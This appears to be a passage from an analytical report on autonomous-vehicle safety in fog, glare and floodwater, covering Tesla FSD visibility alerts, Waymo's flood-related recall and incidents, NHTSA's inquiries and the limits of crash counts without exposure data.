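The alert in the first row is correct, and a benchmark would count it as a detection, but the car hits the obstacle before the driver can touch the brake. The miss rate and the AUROC don't take time into account. If the vehicle ahead were moving at a steady 54 km/h, the gap would close at half the speed and 39 metres would be enough for the faster driver.

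These are assumed values. To do the same calculation for the actual crashes, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, and for the speed at impact. It has also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. The car keeps moving during each of these steps. If a detector waits for one second of bad images, so that a brief flash of sunlight doesn't set it off, the car travels 30 metres in that time at the assumed speed.

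In fog, an alert that waited for the obstacle to appear would come too late. If visibility is 60 metres, a stationary car comes into view two seconds before impact, and even the driver who reacts faster hits it at 95 km/h. The alert has to respond to the fog itself. The car could also slow down by itself. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds can stop within 60 metres from about 73 km/h. Slowing automatically to that speed would help even if the driver ignored the alert. NHTSA has asked whether FSD brakes or slows the car before it hands over control.

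### A robotaxi that slowed but did not stop

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the software must carry out the first response. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that an unoccupied Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026 and was swept into Salado Creek. No one was hurt.

The car had at least partly recognised the danger. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves, Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report describes the general defect as a car that, on faster roads, may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane it may be unable to cross. Press accounts differ on the speed. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas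 following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the car entered the water at roughly 40 mph (64 km/h). However, the recall report gives 40 mph as the road's speed limit, and ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) also reports that the car entered at a reduced speed.

The failure was therefore mainly in how the car responded to the water. A more sensitive water detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. This is Waymo's own account, though, and the company left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The word "potentially" allows for at least two explanations. The software may have judged the water too deep but had no rule to stop on a road of that speed, or it may have detected the water but been unsure of its depth. The car has to distinguish deep water from shallow water, as well as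 from dry road, to avoid stopping for every puddle.

The report doesn't say how far the car was from the water when it detected it, so late detection could also have contributed. A car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road needs about 49 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared. But Waymo says the car proceeded, and doesn't describe it braking fully and failing to stop in time.

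The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100%, which refers to their design, not to how many had entered floodwater. As an interim remedy, Waymo added weather-related controls and revised its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads when flood risk is high. This narrows the ODD but doesn't change how the cars respond to water. All affected cars had the interim remedy on the day of the incident. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA notes that the final remedy is still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

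Such restrictions can be based on weather-service warnings, without a camera. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April. A warning for a whole area doesn't identify which streets are under water, but it can be a reason to keep the fleet off low-lying roads.

### Later storms

Waymo's cars were soon in floodwater again despite the restrictions. On 20 May, a journalist in Atlanta rode in a Waymo car that drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded, according to AccuWeather. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of another car that had stopped in water almost up to its headlights. The interim remedy targeted faster roads, so it may not have covered these streets. Neither report gives the streets' speed limits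 or establishes whether the cars had detected the water.

Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. AccuWeather attributes the pauses to both recent incidents and forecasts of more rain, so Waymo may have paused service in some cities where no car had entered floodwater.

On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded road. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, attributes traffic jams to several cars that could not navigate the flooded streets. Waymo paused the service around 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo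 suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The smaller fleet limited how many cars could get stuck, but some of those still on the road did.

It isn't clear from these reports whether the car at the intersection drove into the water by mistake or stopped there because it detected the water. Stopping would be better than driving on, as happened in San Antonio, but a stopped car can also block an ambulance or stand in rising water. A safe fallback would have to include a place to stop or a way to turn round.

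Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* shows that neither addresses flooding.

### Crash counts without exposure

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. The number of Teslas, 3.2 million, is not enough, because many of them may rarely use FSD. Nine crashes in 10 million kilometres of such driving would be one per 1.1 million kilometres, while nine in a billion kilometres would be one per 111 million. To judge whether either rate is high, NHTSA would also need the rate for human drivers in similar fog and glare.

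The agency has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward. These figures would help, but the agency didn't ask Tesla to separate clear weather from fog. They also exclude November 2023, when the fatal crash happened, so dividing all nine crashes by this mileage would give a misleading rate.

The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Even if the count were complete, nine crashes would be few enough for chance to matter. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is about 4 to 17.

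Crash counts alone also aren't enough to calculate the detector's miss rate. Nine failures could have come from twenty episodes of poor visibility or from twenty million, and most missed episodes probably end without a crash because the road is clear or the driver brakes in time. A crash count reflects the product of all the factors in the risk formula for missed inputs, so it isn't enough to determine each factor separately.

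Waymo's record has the same gap. The recall report describes one event but doesn't give the number of flooded lanes the fleet encountered, detected or avoided. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but that average comes mostly from driving on dry or merely wet roads and could hide poor performance in floods. If Waymo takes more cars off the road before storms, flood incidents should fall even if the software still responds to water as it did in San Antonio. To find out whether the response has improved, an investigator would have to compare the number of flooded lanes the cars reached with the number they entered, before and after each change.
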